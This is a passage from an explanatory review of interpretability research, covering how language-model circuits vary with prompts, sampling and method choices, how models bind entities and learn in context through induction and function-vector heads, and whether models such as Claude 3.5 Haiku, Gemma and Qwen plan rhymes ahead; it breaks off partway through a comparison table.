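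Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the core of the study with subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a distracting noun of the opposite number. Another 75 circuits had transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%, and the connections shared by most conditions again accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance. Only one of the five models showed a reliable advantage, 1.9 points, for circuits tested on their own band. Other patterns from the copying task did not recur. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, so it would have been wrong to infer from the copying task that rare words generally need bigger circuits. In four of the five models, circuits for more common nouns transferred better.

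The authors also note that they used one model family, two tasks and one way of varying the prompts, and that they did not repeat the patching between bands for subject-verb agreement. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so two bands could use the same connection at different words and their circuits would still look the same. The authors did not examine features inside components either, so they could have missed the sort of difference that Franco and colleagues found between prompt families in the indirect-object task, where the same heads exchange different signals.

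### How much circuits vary by chance

Even when the task stays the same, a new sample of prompts gives a somewhat different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation with the bootstrap. They randomly sampled prompts from the original dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. Then they reran the entire circuit search. They did this 100 times.

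Across three tasks (indirect objects, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) and three models, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have about that index if they shared 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.799, but the authors did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, so the two averages cover different tasks.

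Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Researchers generally use a fast approximation instead, and with that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A connection near the cut-off can easily be in the circuit for one sample and out of it for the next.

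One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means they share about 89% of their connections. This is a sensible test of whether a published list of connections is reproducible, but a circuit can fail it and still describe a stable computation. In the largest Pythia model, copying circuits from the same band had an average index of only 0.385, yet each worked about as well on the prompts used to find another circuit as on its own.

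### Choices that researchers could defend

Besides chance, circuits vary with researchers' choices about how to score connections, what to put in place of ablated activity, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of such choices on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published implementations. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

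A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components took part. A company might file a statement of this kind under the European Union's AI Act. The statements disagreed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common one (41% of circuits) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) located it in the late layers.

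Mahale offers this as a reply to phantom specialization. If all these circuits did the same work, they should succeed and fail on the same examples, but their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, and every circuit from their four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Mahale's circuits range from 10 connections to 10,000, and the smallest gave the right answer only about half the time, so two of them hardly count as two implementations of the task. Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. But size doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Kappa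 stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time but made their few errors on different examples.

The result covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160M had not been run when the paper appeared. For that model and task, it is strong evidence that a single choice of settings is not enough to identify the layers responsible for a behaviour.

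### Explanations of systems with nothing to explain

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the thousands of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for a similar result in AI research, where someone runs a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation.

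The paper demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model. Probes trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones did far better than guessing at every layer. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 versions of BERT with random weights in place of the learned ones. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions. Words carry a good deal of information about sentiment and grammar, and some of it survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can beat guessing without using anything the model learned.

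The proposed remedy is to compare the trained model with B randomized copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + B)

With 20 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's experiments are on probes, but the test also applies to circuits. If a search finds an equally convincing circuit in a randomized network, the circuit found in the trained model is not evidence of anything the model learned.

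### Shared heads under different prompts

Prompts that look much less alike than common and rare words do can still rely on shared components. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that give an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Performance depends heavily on the prompt. On one set of antonym questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, varied by a factor of four with the prompt's style and wording.

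Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output, when translated directly into words, describes the task, which they call lexical task heads. For capital cities, one such head gives "cities" and "towns" whether the prompt contains instructions or examples. Across 17 simple tasks in the instruction-tuned version of the model, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words matches a prepared list on at least a tenth of the prompts.

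The patching test is therefore more persuasive than the count. Yang and colleagues averaged these heads' activity under one style of prompt and patched it into a bare "Japan:", which does not specify a task. Activity from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while activity from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance.

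On prompts that the model got wrong, the same heads were less active, and amplifying them corrected some of the errors. Two prompts can therefore produce very different accuracy because they activate the same mechanism to different degrees. But instructions and examples share only some of their heads. The function vector, another representation of the task identified in earlier work, comes from mostly different heads for instructions than for examples. All 17 tasks have an obvious one-word description, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for more abstract tasks.

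### Stability as a sign of generalization

If a model applies one procedure throughout a task, its circuit should change little between parts of the task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes using this stability to predict where a model will fail. Sun scores every connection by how much its removal hurts performance, without deciding which connections belong to a circuit, then computes the rank correlation between the scores for two subtasks. A high correlation means that the same connections matter most in both.

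Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and tested Gemma-2 2B. The scores fell into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers also sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. In another test, adding brackets to logical expressions containing only "not", "true" and "false" changed which connections mattered in phi-1.5 and lowered its accuracy by 40%, although the brackets didn't change the meaning.

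These are correlations in a few models, and Sun's method cannot distinguish two different algorithms from two implementations of the same one. Sun considers this acceptable because a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex than necessary and should generalize less well. The copying experiments fit that argument poorly, because their circuits varied a great deal while performance still transferred. An unstable circuit is a good reason to test the model on the subtasks concerned, but the evidence of failure has to come from its accuracy on those subtasks.

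### Telling a real difference from an artefact

Before comparing circuits between two conditions, researchers need to know how much circuits vary within one. They can measure this by repeating the circuit search on fresh or resampled prompts. A difference between conditions means little unless it is clearly larger than that variation. Repeating the comparison with another ablation method and another way of scoring connections helps show whether the difference depends on the method used.

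Researchers should then run each circuit, at the edge level, on the other condition's prompts and compare the results with the full model's. This comparison is essential because a circuit can score well by missing what makes a prompt hard, as the indirect-object circuit did. If each circuit works as well on the other condition's prompts as on its own, the structural difference is probably an artefact. If not, there may be two mechanisms, or one of the circuits may be incomplete.

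Interventions on the whole model can separate those possibilities. In the example with two copies of X, suppose the input is 0 and A is forced to 1. The system now outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B still predicts 0, so both components must be part of the explanation. For two conditions, the most convincing result is the one from the two-route models, where one ablation damages only the first behaviour and another damages only the second.

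By these standards, the two groups of subject-verb circuits that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are plausibly two mechanisms, since the groups barely overlap. Ablating each group's connections in the full model and checking whether it still handles the other group's sentences correctly would settle the question more directly than any measure of overlap.

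## From small examples to larger ones

Researchers often identify a mechanism on prompts with two or three items and then present it as the way a model does the task. With twenty items, the model may still use the same mechanism, but it may no longer explain most of the answers. Similarly, a mechanism found in small models may explain less of what large models do. Both problems have occurred in research on how models use information in the prompt.

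### Recalling one fact out of two or three

A model given the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Joe love?" has to connect each person with the right food or drink. Researchers call this entity binding.

Experiments on short lists suggested that models find the answer by position rather than by looking up "Joe" directly. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes an algorithm that marks each character and object with its place in the order of appearance. On this prompt, a model using that algorithm would retrieve the mark "second" for Joe, then use it to find the second item, jam. This is the positional account of binding. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also found that models address stated facts by order of mention, and that the same addresses steer answers in new contexts.

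The positional mechanism is therefore real, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that the main evidence for it covered little of the task. The studies in which it explained behaviour well used two or three groups of items and asked only about the last item in a group. Two studies of longer lists of seven groups also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

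### One prompt, three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and compared the positional mechanism with two alternatives. A prompt of this kind is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

- The positional mechanism stores the fact that Tim is in the fourth pair and outputs the item in the fourth pair, tea.
- The lexical mechanism stores the name "Tim" and outputs the item that goes with it, tea.
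- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself and follows it to the word "tea" in the prompt.

All three mechanisms give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model uses. To tell them apart, the experimenters ran the model on another prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They took the activity at the end of this prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original prompt at the same point, where each mechanism would now give a different answer.

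| Mechanism | What the patched activity carries | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | nothing that the model uses | tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?", even though the mechanism may look redundant. Attention heads carry information only forwards, so the model cannot mark "Tim" with "tea" and then search for that mark. But it can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and retrieve it from there when answering the question.

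The model would also output "pie" if the patch contained the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. To distinguish these possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the patch held a pointer to a word that wasn't in the original prompt. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod", so it can output a word that the prompt doesn't contain.

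### Twenty pairs

In the smallest Gemma 2 model, with two billion parameters, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the model still had some imprecise information about position.

The other two mechanisms compensated for this in the middle of the list. Most of the compensation came from the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and from the lexical mechanism when it came last. The earlier studies had tested only last items, where the reflexive mechanism matters least.

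Longer lists also make longer prompts, and prompt length could have caused the change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler sentences until they were as long as the lists of 20. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups was the main cause.

They then combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives each group *i* in the list a score:

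score(i) = w₁ · bell(i; p) + w₂(l) · [i = l] + w₃(r) · [i = r]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve centred on *p*, wider for groups in the middle of the list. The weights are fitted to the model's answers after patching, using some of the 8,000 possible combinations of *p*, *l* and *r* and keeping the rest for testing.

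The combined formula scored 0.95 on average for this Gemma model on one task, on a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions. Position alone scored 0.44, and giving every group an equal probability scores 0.50. The 0.95 comes from comparing distributions averaged over 150 patched runs. The abstract calls it "95% agreement", which a reader could easily misread as meaning that the formula predicts 95% of answers.

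The 0.44 is also the score for an extreme version of the positional account, which puts all the probability on a single group. With the bell curve, position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asks for. The combined formula is still clearly better, but much of its advantage over the old account comes from treating position as imprecise.

### How far the mixture extends

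The study tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two of the ten tasks, and two of the models on all ten. The pattern was consistent enough that Gur-Arieh and colleagues referred in an appendix to a "universal strategy" for binding.

All nine models, however, encode word order with the same technique, rotary position embedding (RoPE), in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks. Nine of those models were hybrids, which treat word order differently in different layers. The same three mechanisms appeared in the standard RoPE models and the hybrids, but in different proportions. Position had the largest share of the three in every standard RoPE model, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in every hybrid.

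These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. One variant removed RoPE from the layers that see the whole text and kept it in those that see only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. This lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Limiting some layers to a short window while keeping RoPE in the others did not lower the ratio.

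The two architectures also differed in behaviour. When a model had to return several values stored under one label, the hybrid scored 81% and the standard model 35%. When it had to pick one of four entries whose four-word labels shared two words, the hybrid scored 57% and the standard model 85%. A model that retrieves by content should have trouble with similar labels.

The mixture also changes within a single model. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler to a list, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found similar positional blurring when a prompt described someone removing an object from a box, but much less, if any, when the prompt began with two worked examples. None of these experiments covers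 the strongest commercial models, which *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding.

### Induction heads

Worked examples can show a model what the task is, as well as how to format the answer. Given "hot: cold; tall: short; big:", a model can infer that the task is to give the opposite and answer "small". This is called in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's weights.

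Induction heads, which also appear in the indirect-object circuit, provide a simple form of it by continuing sequences that have occurred before. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head uses information from a previous token head in an earlier layer to find "Dursley", and makes that word more likely. The same rule works for any two words, including random ones:

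[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They had in mind a looser form of the rule as well, which matches similar words and not only identical ones. Their measure was how much better a model predicts text once it has read more of it:

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

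Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Across models of many sizes, the difference in loss between tokens near the start of a text and tokens late in it jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token is typically about one and a half times as probable late in the text as near the start.

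The evidence was strongest for the smallest models. A one-layer model cannot form induction heads, and its predictions barely improved over the course of a text. When the experimenters changed the architecture so that one layer could form them, the predictions did improve as the text went on. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They relied instead on the matching times in training and on examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copies random sequences but also matches words across English, French and German. They also argued that since the measurements change smoothly with size, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. That is an inference from small cases to large ones, and they were open about its weakness. They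 rated their evidence for the majority claim in large models as "medium" and correlational, and called the case as a whole preliminary. The caution didn't last. By 2025, induction heads were the prevailing explanation of how models learn from examples, according to Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, an experimenter takes a prompt with ten examples and shuffles the answers so that they no longer demonstrate the task. The experimenter then patches in a single head's average activity from intact prompts:

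score = P(right answer, head patched) − P(right answer, head not patched)

A head with a high score supplies information about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. At first, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But heads with high induction scores also tend to have fairly high function-vector scores, so some of the damage could have come from removing function-vector heads.

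They therefore repeated the ablations of induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, then ablated function-vector heads while leaving the top 2% of induction heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still did serious damage. This difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two ablations had similar effects, so testing that model alone would have given no reason to expect the difference in larger ones.

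In the larger of these models, then, accuracy on tasks defined by a few examples (few-shot accuracy) depends mainly on function-vector heads. This result applies to prompts with examples, because when a prompt gives instructions instead, mostly different heads supply the function vector.

Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise, while function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as strong induction heads, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. One could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still develop, but they leave this to future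 work.

### Two measures with one name

The two papers appear to disagree about which heads drive in-context learning because they use different measures. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss fell over a text, and Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the fall in loss instead, their result reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads.

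This makes sense given what each measure rewards. In a novel, a surname becomes easier to predict once it has appeared, and copying is enough to explain the improvement. In "hot: cold; tall: short; big:", the answer "small" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. Olsson and colleagues knew of both measures and chose falling loss because it does not depend on a selection of tasks. They noted that, on average, it correlates with few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt propose calling falling loss "token-loss difference" to avoid confusing the two.

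The dispute is only partly about terminology. The 2022 hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Even when in-context learning is measured by falling loss, the advantage of induction heads over function-vector heads shrank as models grew, and nobody has shown that induction heads account for most of it at the largest scales.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models of a 3-billion-parameter design, trained on the same text. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads mattered more for falling loss. One model was standard, one had started with four layers and grown by copying them, and one ran a block of layers twice. When Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads, the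 grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the standard one. How much these heads contribute therefore depends on more than model size.

### Symbolic induction heads

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction could work on something more abstract than particular words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found good evidence of this in Llama 3 70B, though in different heads. Their prompts contain two examples of a rule and an unfinished third, such as "pen fox pen", "sun hat sun", "cup map". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "cup". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "map". The model was right 95% of the time, even though the words are random and associations learned in training don't help.

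They describe a circuit with three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. The second "pen" matches the first word of its group, so these heads mark it as an A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of marks. Both complete examples end in A, so the third should too.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, "cup".

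Removing the top-scoring heads of any of these types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing control heads from the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left. Symbolic induction scores barely correlated with ordinary induction scores (0.13) but strongly with function-vector scores (0.82). So on this task, function-vector heads seem to perform induction over roles instead of words.

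This mechanism is more general than word-for-word copying because it applies a rule to words that aren't in the examples. It isn't fully abstract, since the activity of the first two types of head still holds some information about the particular words. The paper also tests only two rules in one format, which is a narrow basis for the "abstract reasoning" in its title.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) tested whether the circuit exists even when performance is poor. With one example, Gemma 2 2B completed ABA patterns correctly only 17% of the time. Largely the same heads were active as with ten examples, though some contributed up to eight times as much with ten. Patching in their activity from a ten-example prompt raised accuracy to 88%. Wessel also found the circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The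 low score with one example would have been a poor reason to conclude that the small model lacked the circuit.

Wessel also added a function vector to prompts with no examples. This raised the rate at which Gemma followed the ABA rule from 1% to 86%, but the rate was only 13% when the retrieval heads were removed. So the function vector can largely replace the second stage of the circuit but still depends on the third. The same growth in signal appeared on simple letter-string analogies, and Wessel leaves open whether it extends to richer reasoning.

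The same general pattern can depend on different heads in different tasks, so knowing which heads infer a rule in one task is not enough to predict which will do so in another. In off-by-one addition, for example, the examples add one to every sum, so that 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified six heads that carry the extra step from the examples to a new sum. With 16 examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Without the six heads, it went back to ordinary addition every time. Like the symbolic induction heads, these six perform induction over something more abstract than words. But the symbolic induction heads are nearly the same as the function-vector heads, while these six do not overlap with the function-vector heads.

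## From one model to language models in general: planning ahead

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet and found that it had candidate rhymes ready before it began the second line. Language models write one word at a time, and the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Researchers then looked for planning in other models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One paper says that planning is "not universal", and another calls it "a universal mechanism".

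### "Rabbit"

After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", the model tended to end the line in "green", but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line, where the "rabbit" features made "like" more probable. Without them, the model chose a transition that suited "habit".

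The evidence so far concerns one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This shows that Haiku can write towards a word it has been given, but not that it usually picks one for itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that either their tool missed some features or Haiku does not always plan.

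They offered this case study, like their others, only as an existence proof. They suspected that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but wrote that they "cannot guarantee it", and they listed other models and the effect of scale as open questions. They were less careful in their discussion section, where they wrote that "models" think ahead about their goals. The company's public summary, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), states that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" before mentioning that the evidence comes from poetry. The title of a news report in The Decoder, *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, limits the claim to Claude and to poetry. A project page on the funding site Manifund undersells the finding by describing the evidence as a single piece for a single prompt, which is fair to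 the detailed circuit but ignores the 25 poems.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Google's Gemma-2-2B. (Two of them had earlier tested the indirect-object circuit on repeated names.) They count a feature as planning for a later word if it meets two criteria:

1. Future-token encoding: when the experimenters translate the feature directly into vocabulary, the later word is among its top entries.
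2. Precursor influence: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next word, changes at least one word between that and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

If a feature meets the first criterion but matters only just before the model writes the word, they call it improvisation.

Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. They seemed to combine cues about sound with cues about compulsion, which fits both "had to grab it" and "habit". The two models produced the same kind of line in different ways, which refutes the claim that any model able to complete this couplet must plan it. But it doesn't show that Gemma-2-2B always improvises. The search covered only features in the perceptron blocks, and just enough of them to recover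 at least 60% of the model's prediction.

The same model did plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. One was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the "1" that would come eight tokens later was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

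Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of the exercises as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. Their method can't classify an exercise when, for example, the later word already appears in the prompt or suppressing a feature turns the output into nonsense. These counts are therefore a poor estimate of how often the model plans, but they show that it uses both strategies. The researchers found no clear rule for which strategy it would use, and it sometimes switched between successive predictions.

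The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. It still planned in many of the planning exercises, sometimes for the wrong word. Asked to form the largest number from a list of digits, it planned to write "max" and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model already does.

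### Forward and backward planning

A probe can sometimes read a model's future output from its present activity, and several earlier studies treated this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, disagree. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future outputs, but counting requires no plan. Hanna led the greater-than study, and Ameisen is one of the authors of the "rabbit" paper. They require an internal representation that does two things:

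- Forward planning: it causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later on.
- Backward planning: it causes the model to write a context that prepares for that word or concept.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin", which it will write after "is". That could be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if representing "Austin" also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

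Their simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an", but only because the next word will be "accountant". They tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen-3, an open family from Alibaba. Every model did well when the right article was "a", which is much more common and can be chosen without planning. The two smallest models never chose "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

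Features for the upcoming noun were partly responsible for the models choosing "an" correctly. Setting these features to zero made the models worse on "an" cases and hardly affected "a" cases. Multiplying their activity by five corrected many of the errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while amplifying random features did not. The weaker models therefore had some of the mechanism but often failed to activate it.

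The "accountant" feature might favour "an" simply by association. But when Hanna and Ameisen amplified it again with all the other features frozen, the effect was much weaker, so part of it must pass through intermediate features. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. They reply that models also plan the verb in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is unlikely to be treated as a unit. These are good replies, but the plan reaches only one word ahead, and a Spanish version of the test, with "el" and "la", was less successful.

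Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed exactly with about 60% of them. The researchers then weakened the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they took the second lines the model had written with and without steering and removed the last word from each. They then had the steered model finish both. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, it should have been easier to finish with that rhyme, but the model did equally well on both. The circuits suggest this is because Qwen-3 writes most of the line with little planning, then detects that the end is near, looks back at the first line and retrieves the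 sound it has to match.

In a small minority of couplets, however, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the largest model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen take these features to be possible plans for a short phrase. Because the circuits for articles and for couplets are different, they conclude that models acquire planning one kind of task at a time.

### Twenty-three open models

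Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested far more models: 23 from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These include 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, so the 23 models amount to at most 12 independent cases.

To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added a vector to its activity at a single position near the end of the first line:

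vector = 1.5 × (average activity for lines that rhyme with "pain" − average activity for lines that rhyme with "sick")

After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed without steering.

Successful steering at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of forward planning than it seems. It worked in every model, but usually in the lower layers, where much of the activity represents the word the model has just read. If steering makes the activity for "sick" resemble the activity for "pain", even a model that selects its rhyme only at the end of the next line will rhyme with "pain", because it uses the altered activity from the first line.

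Their test of backward planning avoids this problem. They deleted each first line, removed the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new ending. Any tendency towards the original rhyme then has to come from the wording of the second line. All 23 models returned to that rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the models returned to the new rhyme about as reliably as they returned to the original rhyme in ordinary lines.

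Maar and colleagues also steered models at the end of a question, from an answer such as "an eye" towards one such as "a heart". The article changed along with the noun in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never chose "an", but the two results are compatible, because a shift in how often a model writes "an" is much easier to achieve than consistent success.

The results for couplets are harder to reconcile, since both studies include Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen found that the wording of the line does not favour the rhyme, while Maar and colleagues found that it does. Hanna and Ameisen left both the first line and the steering in place, and these influence the rhyme so strongly that they could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test, which removed both and looked for any effect above chance. The effect may also be confined to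 the last few words. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme forward and mostly influence the output towards the end of the line. A model that prepares a short phrase like "in a golden light", but not the whole line, could produce both sets of results. Running both tests on the same lines would show whether this explanation is right.

### What the line break contains

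Haiku's plan was at the line break, so Ma and Rui looked there in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They trained probes on the activity at the break to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets they did far better, and their advantage over probes placed one token later grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

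Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took the activity at the line break after a line ending in "fear" and patched it into a couplet whose first line ended in "fright", then did the same with four other pairs of words. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time. No other model exceeded 7%, and Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, switched 2% of the time. When they patched the last word of the first line instead, the Llama model switched 75% of the time. So the information is present at the line break in many models, but most of them take the rhyme from the word itself.

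In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect of patching the break. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts. But the contrast between models is large, and steering gave the same result in the largest model of each family. Maar and colleagues also found strong steering at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, as well as in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Since a 9-billion-parameter model has this mechanism and a 70-billion-parameter one apparently lacks it, size alone cannot explain which models have it.

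### Five standards for planning

Lindsey and colleagues gave no formal definition, so their row in this table describes the evidence they relied on.

| Study | What the model must represent early | What that must affect | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Candidate words for the end of the line | The last word and the wording before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, at least sometimes |
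| Nainani and colleagues | One particular word that is not in the prompt | The next word, a word in between and the later word | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
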